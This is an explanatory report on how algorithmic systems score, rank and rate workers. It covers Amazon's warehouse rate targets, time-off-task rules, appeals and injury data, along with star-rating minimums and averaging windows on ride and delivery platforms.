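# Algorithmic ranking and rating of workers by productivity: how the systems work, how scores are appealed, and whether they are fair

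## Productivity scores, rankings and ratings, and what makes them fair

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline work, whether by simple rules or by machine learning. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) traces the term to a 2015 study of ride-hailing companies, which oversaw their drivers without conventional employment. Employers have since adopted similar methods in warehouses, call centres, shops and offices. Much of this software evaluates people by turning records of their work into a number, which the employer or platform uses to decide who gets a warning, a bonus or no more work.

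A productivity score is a number, such as units per hour, computed from records of a person's work. The calculation may be a single division. Riso and colleagues distinguish systems that follow fixed if-then rules, which outsiders can audit fairly easily, from systems that use machine learning to find patterns in large amounts of data and make predictions from them.

### From a scan to a warning

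In October 2017, Amazon warned a worker at a New Jersey warehouse that he might lose his job. He scanned and verified items, and after weeks of beating his target, his rate had dropped to 164 items an hour, against a target of about 175, Claims Journal reported. *Declaration of Alexsis Stephens* (2020), a sworn statement by an Amazon human resources director, describes the company's general procedure for such cases. Most scoring systems follow some version of the same steps.

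A score like his begins with recorded events. Amazon stored the data from every scan and computed indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), the French data protection regulator CNIL's account of its case against the company. In *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) describe apps that record a driver's location, speed and braking, and a "work diary" on the freelance site Upwork that counts keystrokes and takes six screenshots an hour.

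Next the software computes a measure. A worker who scans 1,640 items in ten hours has a rate of 164 items an hour. Another common measure is the share of the shift spent working. In a spreadsheet published by the HELP Committee, which handles labour matters in the US Senate, one Amazon worker has 4.48 hours on task out of 8.53, or 52.5%.

The raw figure then needs adjusting to exclude time when workers aren't expected to scan, such as lunch. Amazon's "time off task" is the time in a shift when a worker's scanner shows no activity and no exemption applies. Stephens stated that paid breaks and lunch were exempt automatically, while a manager could exempt time lost to other causes, such as a problem at the workstation. Time lost to a problem that nobody reports to the manager therefore still counts. Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), instructions for managers at the JFK8 warehouse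 in New York, gives a calculation that subtracts 12 minutes for team meetings and 17 for each paid break. On a shift with two paid breaks, 90 minutes of inactivity become 90 − 12 − 34 = 44 minutes.

The system then compares the worker's score or rank with a threshold for a warning, pay change or removal. The threshold may be a fixed number or a position among colleagues, such as Amazon's slowest 5%. When a worker fell below the line, Amazon's system drafted a warning that the worker could not see. Managers reviewed the drafts weekly and, Stephens stated, frequently exempted many of the people named in them. Platforms can also deactivate workers, which means removing their access to the app and so ending or suspending their work there. Baiocco and colleagues describe sites for small online tasks that deactivate low-rated workers with no human involved.

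The last two steps are review and appeal. Human review is done by a person who can weigh the worker's explanation and change the outcome. At Amazon, this was a "seek to understand" conversation before any warning. An appeal is a request for someone with the power to change a score, or a decision based on it, to reconsider it. At JFK8, eligible workers could appeal some disciplinary decisions to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of hourly staff. Stephens wrote the declaration for Amazon's defence in a lawsuit, so it is better evidence of the company's rules than of how managers applied them.

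### Absolute scores, rankings and ratings

The New Jersey worker's 164 was an absolute score. He reached 94% of his target, and nothing his colleagues did that day could have changed the figure.

A worker's ranking depends on how others did. Suppose twenty packers share a shift, the two slowest pack 90 and 92 boxes an hour, and the employer warns the slowest 5%, which is one person. If everybody packed ten more boxes an hour, the slowest packer would pack 100 and still get the warning. With a fixed target of 95, both slow packers would have gone from failing to passing. In practice, fixed targets often depend on other workers' results too, because employers derive them from recent performance. Amazon based its targets on the rates of the previous five weeks, according to Stephens, so a workforce that sped up could face higher targets later.

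Some rankings are called ratings. Baiocco and colleagues report that programming-contest platforms, for example, use the Elo system, which compares a contestant's result with the result expected against those opponents. In the standard chess version, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 200 gives an expected score of 0.76, so the player loses many more points for a defeat than they gain for a win.

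A rating here means a judgement by a person or a model, usually averaged over many jobs. A single low rating affects the average more when a worker has done fewer jobs. A driver with 49 five-star trips and one one-star trip averages 4.92, while a newcomer with nine five-star trips and one one-star trip averages 4.6. Managers may also do the rating. *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (Angelo, 2026) describes an evaluation that starts from the employee's own account of the work rather than from scanner data. It is also common to combine several kinds of information in one score. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) describes a company that gave each contractor a single "kharma" figure, based on ratings from managers, peers and clients and on the contractor's record of meeting budgets and deadlines.

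Ratings can also be one-way or two-way. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, clients could rate workers but workers could not rate clients. Kellogg and colleagues note that this made it hard to sanction abusive clients or warn others about them. In a two-way system, each side rates the other. Suppose a passenger gives two stars to a driver who has averaged 4.9 over 20 trips, and the driver gives five stars to the passenger, who has averaged 4.5 over 10. The driver's average falls to 4.76 and the passenger's rises to 4.55. If only passengers could give ratings, only the driver's average would change.

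### Older ways of measuring workers

Employers counted output long before they had software. Under a piece rate, the employer pays workers for each item they finish. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted time study, in which an observer with a stopwatch broke a job into movements, timed them and set a standard for everyone. Baiocco and colleagues treat Taylor's "scientific management" as a direct forerunner of algorithmic management, because both depend on standard tasks and both move knowledge of the work from workers to managers. Counting suited office work less well, and large firms relied on managers to grade office staff. Some imposed a forced distribution, a rule that fixes what share of staff must receive each grade. General Electric made the practice famous under Jack Welch, its chief executive from 1981 to 2001. Managers had to place 20% of staff at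 the top, 70% in the middle and 10% at the bottom, and people in the bottom group risked dismissal.

Star ratings came from online marketplaces, where strangers needed some reason to trust each other. eBay introduced feedback between buyers and sellers in 1996, and in 2020 Kellogg and colleagues listed Uber, Lyft, Airbnb, Upwork and TripAdvisor among the companies that relied on ratings from users. Hotel managers had begun to monitor their staff using reviews that guests wrote for other travellers. Kellogg and colleagues think the newer methods differ from older ones mainly in scope and speed. A supervisor's appraisal often came months after the work, whereas a scanner or an app can produce feedback during the shift.

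### Four questions about a score

Software applies the same rules to everyone, but Baiocco and colleagues point out that the rules can be unfair. A score's fairness depends at least on whether it measures the work, is stable, and treats groups alike, and on whether workers can understand and contest it.

Validity is how far a score measures the work it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, start from the fact that nobody can observe a quality such as a teacher's effectiveness directly. An employer has to infer it from something visible, and the inference may fail. They cite a teacher who got a low score from a model based on pupils' test results while the principal, colleagues and parents all gave excellent reviews. Items per hour looks safer, since the items are real, but it leaves out quality. Amazon's French warehouses had a separate indicator for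 items scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the principle that very fast scanning makes errors likelier. A plain hourly count rewards exactly those scans. (CNIL held the indicator unlawful; France's highest administrative court disagreed in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, because its purpose was to catch mistakes and it did not set a pace.)

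A valid measure can still jump about. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between workers and not chance. If each weekly score is a worker's usual rate plus luck, then

reliability = variance of usual rates / (variance of usual rates + variance of luck).

Suppose workers' usual rates differ with a standard deviation of 6 items an hour, and luck (awkward items, a slow conveyor) adds a standard deviation of 8. Reliability is then 36/(36 + 64) = 0.36, and nearly two-thirds of the variance in one week's table is noise. Averaging over four weeks cuts the variance of luck to 16, if luck is independent from week to week, and raises reliability to 0.69. Jacobs and Wallach describe a real case in which a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language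 models as judges, treats random errors as a matter of reliability and systematic errors as a matter of validity. For example, a worker who always gets the heavy aisle may have a stable score that is wrong every week.

Systematic errors become a problem of bias when they affect some groups more than others. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating sites, where men overstate their height more often than women and by more, so averaging many profiles doesn't remove the gap. Customer ratings can have a similar problem, called rater bias, in which groups of workers who did equally good work get different ratings. If one customer in ten takes a star off every driver from some minority, those drivers will average 0.1 stars less however many trips they make. Automated measurements can also be biased. Riso and colleagues mention shift software whose standard task times could disadvantage older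 or less able-bodied workers if the times were based on younger, fitter colleagues.

Transparency is how much a worker can find out about which events the employer records, how the score is calculated from them, and where the threshold lies. Contestability also requires that the worker can learn the grounds for a score, respond to them and have errors corrected. Amazon's workers could look up their own figures at kiosks, which is a fair degree of transparency, but they needed evidence to dispute them. In sample records from JFK8, described in the AI Incident Database, a worker "does not remember" the reason for an 11-minute gap and had only memory to set against the scanner's log. Riso and colleagues discuss a proposal to give workers counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For the man in New Jersey, that would have been about eleven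 more items an hour. Such an explanation gives a worker a goal but doesn't explain why the target was 175.

Better statistics will not settle every dispute about fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that fairness has several meanings, some of which conflict, and that arguments that look technical are often about values. For example, two people can agree that a score is accurate but disagree about whether anyone should lose a job over it.

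### The case for measured scores and the case against

Employers compare these systems with supervisors who judge from memory, who can favour friends and may leave no record to check. Software applies one definition to every worker on every shift and keeps the data. Riso and colleagues accept that algorithms can evaluate performance more consistently and reduce favouritism, provided the employer designs them carefully, discloses how they work and consults staff. But they also cite an OECD survey in which most of the managers asked in France, Germany, Italy and Spain thought the tools either made no difference to bias or, on balance, increased it. Companies also regard measurement as ordinary business. Amazon told a federal court in October 2020 that setting productivity goals was an "unremarkable practice" in every sector, and a spokesperson quoted in Insurance Journal's *French Regulator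 Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024) called warehouse management systems necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. CNIL fined the company but accepted that the demands of the business could justify the scanners themselves.

Critics answer that a score can be consistent and still leave out the reasons for a worker's results. A scanner records a gap but not the jammed conveyor that caused it, and the worker has to explain afterwards, if anyone asks. This is worse when workers can't see how they are scored. Riso and colleagues describe how an employee might be put on an improvement plan because of a low "engagement" score, without being told how the software calculated it or which behaviour lowered it. Pace is another complaint. The Senate HELP Committee counted three separate speed requirements in Amazon's warehouses (tasks per hour, time per task and limits on idle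 time) and accused the company of putting speed before safety. None of the four questions above covers this complaint, since a target could be valid, stable, unbiased and fully explained and still be too fast to sustain over a ten-hour shift. How often that happens is harder to establish. Riso and colleagues link these systems to heavier workloads and stress, but find that the effects vary a good deal with the sector and how the employer uses the tools.

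## Company and court records: how warehouse rankings work and how employees appeal them

Most of what outsiders know about Amazon's warehouse scores comes from documents that the company wrote for its own managers or had to produce for courts, labour officials and Congress. These documents describe the rules in detail, but they date from different years and sometimes contradict each other. Nearly all concern the United States.

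### The target and the slowest 5%

Stephens stated in 2020 that Amazon set each productivity target at the 25th percentile of recent rates, a speed that 75% of workers were already reaching or beating. The company reset targets at least once a quarter, and as often as weekly in busy periods. Workers who missed the target could face discipline only if they were also among the slowest 5%.

Suppose 200 people stow goods at one site. When Amazon sets the target, about 50 of them are working below it. The software drafts warnings for the slowest 5%, which is ten people, though some of them may be slow only by bad luck. The other 40 face no formal penalty, although a manager may still talk to them. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes software that gave low-level managers a daily list of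 workers to check on. One of these managers said she had to speak to the lowest performers on every shift and find out why they were slow.

In a letter to three members of Congress, Amazon (2020) said it exempted people with under 160 hours in their current job and people who had done that job for less than five hours in the past five weeks. By 2024 it was ranking workers each week, with a minimum of five hours in that week. Someone who had packed boxes for five hours could be ranked against people who had packed for forty, even though luck has more effect on results over fewer hours.

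According to internal documents from 2020 that the committee obtained, the software picked out workers in the bottom 5% only if their rate was half the target or less. With a target of 300 items an hour, that means 150 or below, and in some weeks there might be nobody that slow. This condition would make the ranking much milder, but neither Stephens nor the 2020 letter mentions it, and the committee could not find out whether Amazon still applied it. In earlier years, Amazon penalised workers who were faster than that. In December 2018 it gave Gerald Bryson, who counted stock at the JFK8 warehouse in New York, a write-up for 295 items an hour, 62% of the expected 478.

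The 5% threshold has also changed. Amazon suspended rate discipline on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic and resumed it on 7 October with a threshold of 3%. Among the 200 stowers, that would cut the number who could be warned from ten to six. The 3% rule seems to have still been in use in spring 2022, when Amazon defended its dismissal of Tristan Dutchin, a union organiser at JFK8. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2022) said Dutchin had received five warnings since the previous summer and was "consistently performing in the bottom 3%". Amazon returned to 5% at some later point, as its lawyers confirmed to the committee in September 2024.

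### Time off task

A worker with a good rate can still get a warning for gaps between scans. Amazon counted only gaps longer than five minutes, but added the full length of each one to the day's total. A worker who paused for 36 minutes in a day would have all 36 counted if they were split into six pauses of six minutes, but none if they were split into nine pauses of four minutes.

At JFK8, managers then subtracted the standard allowances for meetings and paid breaks. Take a shift with 76 recorded minutes and two paid breaks. The calculation is 76 − 12 − 34 = 30, and 30 is the lowest total for which Amazon's guidance to the site's managers prescribes a first written warning. With 75 recorded minutes the total is 29 and there is no warning. The penalty depends on the minutes and on any earlier warnings for time off task in the past 12 months:

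| Minutes left after deductions | No earlier warning | After a first written warning | After a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 | First written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 | Final written warning | Final written warning | Dismissal |
| 120 or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Thirty minutes of time off task on each of three shifts in a year would be enough to get a worker with a clean record dismissed. Time off task also counted towards a general limit, under which any worker with two final warnings or six write-ups in 12 months would lose their job.

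Few workers with 30 minutes of time off task would have received a warning, because the rule was partly a ranking. On each shift, managers at JFK8 had to find the "top offender", the person in their team with the most time off task, so a worker with 45 minutes was safe if a colleague had 50. Managers then asked the top offender for an explanation in the "seek to understand" conversation, and could deduct time lost to what the guidance calls "true barriers", such as an error in the tracking system.

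The guidance and Stephens's sworn declaration differ on what happened if the manager accepted the explanation of the worker with the highest total. According to Stephens, nobody else doing that job on that shift could then be disciplined for time off task. Under the guidance, the manager could go on to the person with the next highest total. The two documents may describe different periods, since the guidance is undated. But the court heard only about the rule Stephens described, which is much more lenient.

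Stephens stated that the system did not automatically exempt trips to the toilet, but that managers knew they should not discipline anyone for them. According to a record from a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, a worker there had 48 minutes of idle time one morning in December 2023 and told the manager that it came from several visits to the toilet. The manager exempted 14 minutes, for walking there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

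By then Amazon had officially softened the policy. In June 2021 Dave Clark, who ran the company's consumer business, told US staff that Amazon would average time off task over a longer period, which he did not specify, to get "more signal and less noise". He also said the measure was mainly for finding faulty tools and processes, and only secondarily for finding underperforming employees. The DuPont warning came two and a half years after Clark's announcement and covered less than five hours of work.

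A change of terms may explain this. In 2024 Amazon's lawyers told the committee that the company now recorded "unknown idle time" once a worker had been logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, or was logged on but inactive. It called this "time off task" only when it exceeded an hour in a shift. The DuPont worker's 34 minutes would count as idle time but not as time off task, so a promise to average time off task might not have covered them.

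These 2024 letters are the latest detailed public account of the rules, including the 5% threshold, the weekly comparison and the two measures of idle time. It is unclear how much of this still applies in 2026.

### How much the software decides

In September 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles union disputes, about a dismissal at a Baltimore warehouse. The Verge published the letter in 2019. According to KUOW, a Seattle radio station, the letter described a system that automatically issued warnings unless a manager intervened, and automatically dismissed workers after several warnings. CBS News reported that the warehouse had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly 10% of its workforce. Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system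 dismissed people.

PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes internal instructions from Canada that follow the same pattern as the American rules. The company's ADAPT software compared workers with a target that 75% of them met. Those in the bottom 5% could receive written warnings. The third warning was final, and after that the process could "progress to termination".

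The two sides are probably describing the same procedure. Software measured the work, ranked the workers, drafted the notice and kept count of earlier notices, and a manager could stop the process at any point. Whether this amounts to dismissal by machine depends on how often managers did so, and Stephens gave no figures. Their judgement mattered a great deal if they cancelled half the drafts, but if they cancelled only one in fifty, the software in effect made the decision.

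Dismissal for low rates may have become rarer after 2018. Amazon reported dismissing 25 people for time off task and two for missed targets between January and 21 October 2020 at a warehouse in Fall River, Massachusetts, which had employed about 3,800 people during the year. Two is far fewer than Baltimore's 300, but Amazon had suspended rate discipline for more than half of the period in Fall River, so the count of two covers about 13 weeks of normal enforcement. The declaration mentions no such pause for time off task.

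### The internal appeal

Employees at JFK8 can appeal to a panel or to the site leader, and each has different strengths. A panel made up mostly of hourly workers knows how often a conveyor jams and how far away the toilets are. The site leader can act alone but is also responsible for the building's output.

The appeal was open to Amazon's own hourly employees, full-time, part-time or seasonal, who had worked there for 90 days without a break when the incident happened. Agency workers could not use it, however long they stayed, and neither could managers or hourly staff in human resources, finance or loss prevention. Rate discipline started much sooner than the right to appeal. At 40 hours a week, a new worker reached the 160-hour mark after four weeks but could not appeal until about the thirteenth. In the nine weeks between, a worker who was still learning the job could get a warning and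 challenge it only with the managers who had issued it.

An appeal seems best suited to correcting the facts of a single incident. The panel could learn that a supervisor had sent the worker to another task, that a manager had forgotten to enter an exemption or that someone had subtracted one break instead of two. That last mistake makes a difference of 17 minutes, more than enough to bring a written warning for a clean shift. The guidance covers only "certain disciplinary actions" and does not list the grounds on which a worker could win. Nothing in it suggests that a panel could lower the target, change the 5% threshold or decide that six-minute gaps shouldn't count.

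Workers sometimes got targets changed outside the appeals process. In 2019, packers at Fall River told the general manager at a staff meeting that their targets were too high for the size of the products they were handling. Amazon collected data, found they were right and adjusted the targets. At the same site, it stopped issuing rate warnings to some stowers because full bins were slowing them down. In both cases, the problem was in the measure and affected everyone doing the job. Individual appeals would have been slow to reveal this because each panel would have reviewed only one worker's case.

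The quality of an appeal also depends on the records made at the start. Human resources staff had to file notes of the "seek to understand" conversation and any supporting documents, all of which were required for an appeal. Before a final warning or dismissal, the manager held this conversation in an office and the worker wrote a statement. For a first warning, the manager could hold it on the warehouse floor, and the guidance requires no statement from the worker. Yet after a first warning, the next 30 minutes leads to a final one. By the time the worker's job is at risk, the record of the first warning, which is the weakest part of the file, may be months old.

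Two workers told the Senate committee that they kept their own records in case a manager asked about a gap, one with a timer on a watch and the other in a notebook.

The success rate of these appeals is unknown. Neither the declaration nor the guidance gives totals, and Amazon does not appear to have published any. One success became public because the worker was already well known. Fortune (2023) reported that in 2023 Amazon dismissed Jennifer Bates, a leader of the union campaign at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, then reinstated her with back pay after an internal review. The company said she had not answered requests for information about a period of leave, but that it could have been clearer about what it needed. It also said employees could appeal against most types of dismissal. A spokesperson added that Amazon had encouraged her to appeal (Insurance Journal, *Fired Amazon Labor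 Organizer in Alabama Reinstated After Filing Complaint, Union Says*, 2023).

Bates's case shows that the process can overturn a dismissal and restore lost pay, but it is a poor guide to other workers' chances. Bates had the backing of a union and the national press, and her dispute was about leave paperwork, where a reviewer can check who sent what to whom. A worker who says the conveyor kept stopping during a shift may have no document to support the claim.

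### How many warnings Amazon issued

The best-known figures come from Bryson's case. Amazon dismissed him in April 2020 after a protest over safety, the labour board took up his complaint, and the company had to hand over disciplinary records. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) compiled totals of disciplinary notices for three sites in the year to April 2020. Amazon called these notices "disciplines", and they include warnings, suspensions and dismissals.

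| Warehouse | Notices in a year | Approximate workforce | Notices per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFK8, New York | over 13,000 | 5,300 | 2.5 |
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | over 15,000 | 4,200 | 3.6 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | over 5,000 | 4,800 | 1.0 |

The averages overstate how many notices a typical worker received. Warehouses have high turnover, so more people worked in each building over a year than at any one time, and some people received many notices. The headcounts for Robbinsville and North Haven are also from the end of 2020, several months after the period in question. Even so, Robbinsville issued more than three times as many notices per worker as North Haven. The sites may have had different attendance problems, or their managers may have used their discretion differently.

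It is also uncertain how many of the notices were about productivity. Amazon told Reuters that under a quarter of its feedback to workers concerned "opportunities for improvement", and that most of that was about attendance. Reuters could not check this without the full records. But an internal Amazon chart for January 2019 to July 2020, later published by the Senate committee, shows that write-ups for low speed were by far the most common kind until Amazon paused them. Amazon's practice may have changed by the time it made its statement in 2022, or the company may have sorted the notices differently. The chart is the better evidence for the year that the 13,000 figure covers.

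Individual notices suggest how strict managers could be. A worker in Carteret, New Jersey, received a reprimand at 2:57 a.m. for six minutes off task earlier in the same shift. Someone in New York picked more than 15,800 items correctly in a week and received a write-up for four errors, about one in 4,000. Bryson's file shows how the targets for speed and accuracy conflicted. After a warning for miscounting, he slowed down and got a write-up for his rate. He sped up to 371 an hour and got further write-ups, including some for errors. In January 2019 he counted nearly 8,000 items in four days, accurately enough for Amazon to praise him, but said he could barely walk home from his car. Amazon said the notices did not reflect its current policies and that some managers had disciplined people they should have coached.

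### Speed and injuries

Bryson's swollen feet are part of a larger dispute over whether the pace enforced through these scores injures people. The Senate committee investigated this for 18 months. Nearly 500 workers sent in accounts of their experiences, and staff interviewed 135 of them. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, while Amazon produced 285 documents and no emails.

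The workers described very different rates for different jobs. In warehouses with robots, some had to pick as many as 450 items an hour, and others had to seal 600 small packages an hour, or one every six seconds. (At Fall River, Amazon gave picking targets of 21 to 36 items an hour.) Many also had a "takt time", the average number of seconds allowed between scans. One set of instructions expected 250 items an hour and a takt time of 12 seconds. At 12 seconds each, 250 items take 50 minutes, which would leave ten minutes an hour for everything else. But one worker said that pauses counted towards his average too. If so, a 12-second takt time requires 300 items an hour, which is harder to meet than the hourly rate of 250.

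Amazon has often said that it has no fixed quotas, including in June 2024, when California fined it nearly $6 million over warehouse quotas. The committee called this a word game. In its reply to the report, Amazon said that it based its expectations on what the team at each site was achieving and that the great majority of workers met them. A target set at the 25th percentile fits both Amazon's account and the committee's, because it isn't fixed but workers who fall far enough below it can lose their jobs.

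The injury figures come from reports that employers must file with OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. A recordable injury or illness is one that needs more than first aid, keeps someone off work or restricts what they can do. The rate per 100 full-time workers is

recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked,

because 100 people working 2,000 hours a year put in 200,000 hours. In 2023 Amazon's warehouses had a rate of 6.54, against an average of 4.8 for all US warehouses. When the committee took Amazon out of the comparison group, it found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

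Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees:

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All large US warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon defends this by saying that its buildings in the comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee objects that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses reach 1,000, though both claims can be true if a few buildings are very large. The more serious objection is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of workers in US warehouses of that size, so it is mostly comparing itself with its own warehouses. Even so, its rate is higher in all five years.

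Amazon also says that its recordable rate fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster, and argues that this disproves the idea of a trade-off between speed and safety. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, which can indeed speed up deliveries without anyone working faster. But the fall in the recordable rate looks larger because Amazon measures it from 2019, when the rate was 24% higher than in 2017 by the committee's figures. Measured from 2017, the fall is only about 10%. Nearly all of the improvement since 2019 came in 2020, when the rate dropped by 27%. It rose in 2021, and by 2023 it was almost exactly back to its 2020 level.

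Amazon suspended rate discipline for more than half of 2020. The fall in injuries coincided with this pause, but so much else changed during the pandemic that the timing alone proves little. Amazon set up an internal team, Project Soteria, to find out why injuries had fallen so much. The team used records of about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to compare the effects of 42 factors, including workload, staffing, time off and disciplinary notices. It concluded that the pause in rate discipline had helped to reduce injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, and the team suggested that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible. The team asked to continue the pause while it did more research, but senior managers refused. In August 2020 the team proposed lowering the threshold from 5% to 3%, which Amazon did that October. Amazon now says it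 never used Soteria's work.

Another internal team, Core AI, reviewed the project in 2022 and disagreed, finding no significant causal link between speed and injury. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100, which the team attributed to differences in skill and in what it called "frailty". Amazon regards the review as a refutation of Soteria.

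Both studies have trouble telling cause from effect. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time, so some of the slow workers it counted may have been slow because they were already hurt. Soteria could have the same problem. A worker with a sore back might slow down, get a write-up for speed and report the injury a week later, making the write-up look like the cause. Soteria's second piece of evidence, the general fall in injuries during the pause, avoids this problem but is complicated by everything else that happened in 2020. Core AI also lacked data on targets. It compared fast workers with slow ones, which cannot show what happens when an employer threatens the slow ones with dismissal. That question is more important for judging a system of rankings and warnings, and only Soteria addressed it.

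Amazon has had more success in court. Washington's labour department cited the company in 2021 and 2022 for unsafe conditions at its warehouses. After six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, a judge ruled in 2024 that the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and threw out the citations. HR Grapevine (2024) reported that the state's appeals board then declined to review the decision, and the department indicated that it would appeal again. The ruling is stronger evidence than Amazon's own statements because both sides could question the witnesses. But the judge decided only that the state had not proved its case about particular warehouses, which does not establish that the pace is safe.

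Workers who had been hurt or dismissed had more reason to speak to the committee, and Amazon pointed out that the 135 interviewees were a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 US employees. Interviews like these can show that something happens but not how often. The injury rates don't depend on who volunteered, but they don't show how much is due to scoring rather than to robots, heavy products or differences in how carefully companies report injuries.

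### Written rules and daily practice

The written rule is fairly certain. Amazon's declaration, its letters to Congress and the leaked Canadian instructions had different authors and readers, yet they agree on the 75% target and on penalties for the lowest-ranked workers. Thousands of managers could also have easily contradicted a false account of the basic policy.

How managers applied the rule is harder to establish. When Amazon paused write-ups for speed in 2020, Soteria reported that warehouse managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety, though nothing in the policy required this. The most likely explanations are that managers felt they had to discipline somebody or that they used other rules to keep up the pressure on slow workers. Either would mean that changing the threshold has less effect than the written policy suggests. Warnings could also come late. The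 JFK8 guidance gave managers until the end of the worker's next shift to hold the conversation and deliver a warning, but the DuPont records include two cases in which more than ten days passed, by which time few people could account for an 11-minute gap.

Amazon has the data to settle much of this. Its systems log each drafted warning, and its HR staff file the appeal documents. In Bryson's case, the company told the judge that producing all the notices for one year would be "unduly burdensome" and instead handed over about 600 from several years. Reuters could not tell whether those notices were typical.

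## Platform records and data: customer ratings and two-way ratings

Ride and delivery platforms ask customers whether a driver was polite or the food arrived intact, because nothing records these things the way a warehouse scanner records work. Much of what outsiders know about the resulting scores comes from the platforms' help pages and from policies they give to state labour departments. These sources are good evidence of what a company promises, but the company can change its rules at any time, and few platforms publish figures on how they apply them.

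### From stars to a score

After an Uber trip, the rider can give the driver one to five stars. The driver's score is the average of the last 500 ratings, and riders see it before and during a trip, according to Uber's *How star ratings work*. Drivers see the average and any comments, but can't tell which rider gave which rating.

Lyft averages only the last 100 rides, according to an older article in Business Insider. DoorDash customers rate the food and the delivery separately, and only the delivery rating counts towards the courier's score. The courier blog EntreCourier puts that window at 100 ratings too. Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers for remote work, uses a percentage, the Job Success Score, based on contract outcomes and client feedback. Upwork's help pages warned in October 2026 that freelancers below 79% may struggle to reach new clients, as Hasan and Hasan (2026)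 report in *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?*

Workers on ride and delivery apps can lose access if their customer ratings fall too low. DoorDash's *Dasher Ratings Explained*, an undated help page, gives the minimum as 4.2. Uber's minimum varies by city. Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a presentation for Minnesota officials, lists it as 4.5 in Minneapolis and St Paul in 2023, the lowest in the country. Drivers there received warnings by email and text as they approached the minimum. Those who fell below it lost access until they completed a quality course. They then had "several trips" to improve, and lost their accounts permanently if their ratings stayed too low. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) still lists a rating below the city's minimum as grounds for losing access.

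These minimums disadvantage workers whose customers consider four stars a good rating. A driver or courier with only four-star ratings would fall below the minimum on both platforms.

A score well above the minimum can still affect pay. Uber Pro, the company's US rewards programme, sorts drivers into four tiers, from Blue up to Gold, Platinum and Diamond. Under the terms Uber (2026) last modified on 5 August, drivers in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon need a rating of 4.85 to rise above Blue and 4.75 to stay above it. For a driver whose other ratings are all fives, 18 one-star ratings in 500 give an average of 4.856, and 19 give 4.848. The rest of the country has a newer version, in which a star rating may be one of the conditions. In most of those places, drivers in Gold and above earn 5% more per trip on ordinary rides and get more requests that no other driver can take first.

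In June 2025, Lyft made the driver's rating one of four goals in its rewards programme. Drivers who miss a goal have seven days to recover before they lose their benefits (Lyft, *Introducing Bigger, Better Rewards*, 2025). The benefits include up to 10% cash back on petrol for drivers who use the company's debit card (Lyft, *Fuel your drive and your wallet*).

### How one low rating moves an average

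Once a window is full, each new rating pushes out the oldest one. The average changes by

(new rating − oldest rating) / number of ratings in the window.

Suppose a driver averages 4.90 and receives one star, and the rating that drops out is a five:

| | Last 100 ratings | Last 500 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the average | −0.04 | −0.008 |
| New average | 4.86 | 4.892 |
| Rated trips until the one-star rating drops out | 100 | 500 |
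| Average after ten such ratings in a bad week | 4.50 | 4.82 |

A long window protects drivers against a bad week but makes recovery slower. A driver with 65 one-star and 435 five-star ratings averages 4.48, and three of the one-star ratings must drop out of the window to bring the average back to 4.5. If the one-star ratings are evenly spread, that takes about 23 rated trips, all with five stars. Until an old one-star rating reaches the end of the window, each new five-star rating replaces another and the average doesn't move. The "several trips" that Uber allowed after its course might not be enough, unless the company calculated the score differently at that stage. With a window of 100 ratings, 13 of them one-star, a driver with the same average would need only about eight trips.

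Short windows also leave more to chance. A driver who gets one star on 3% of trips and five on the rest has a long-run average of 4.88. If the ratings are independent, the average of the driver's last 500 ratings will be below 4.85 about 18% of the time, and the average of the last 100 about 35% of the time, even though the service is the same.

Newcomers' scores vary even more. Uber tells drivers to expect their ratings to swing over their first 50 to 100 trips. A driver with a single one-star rating needs 26 five-star ratings to reach an average of 4.85.

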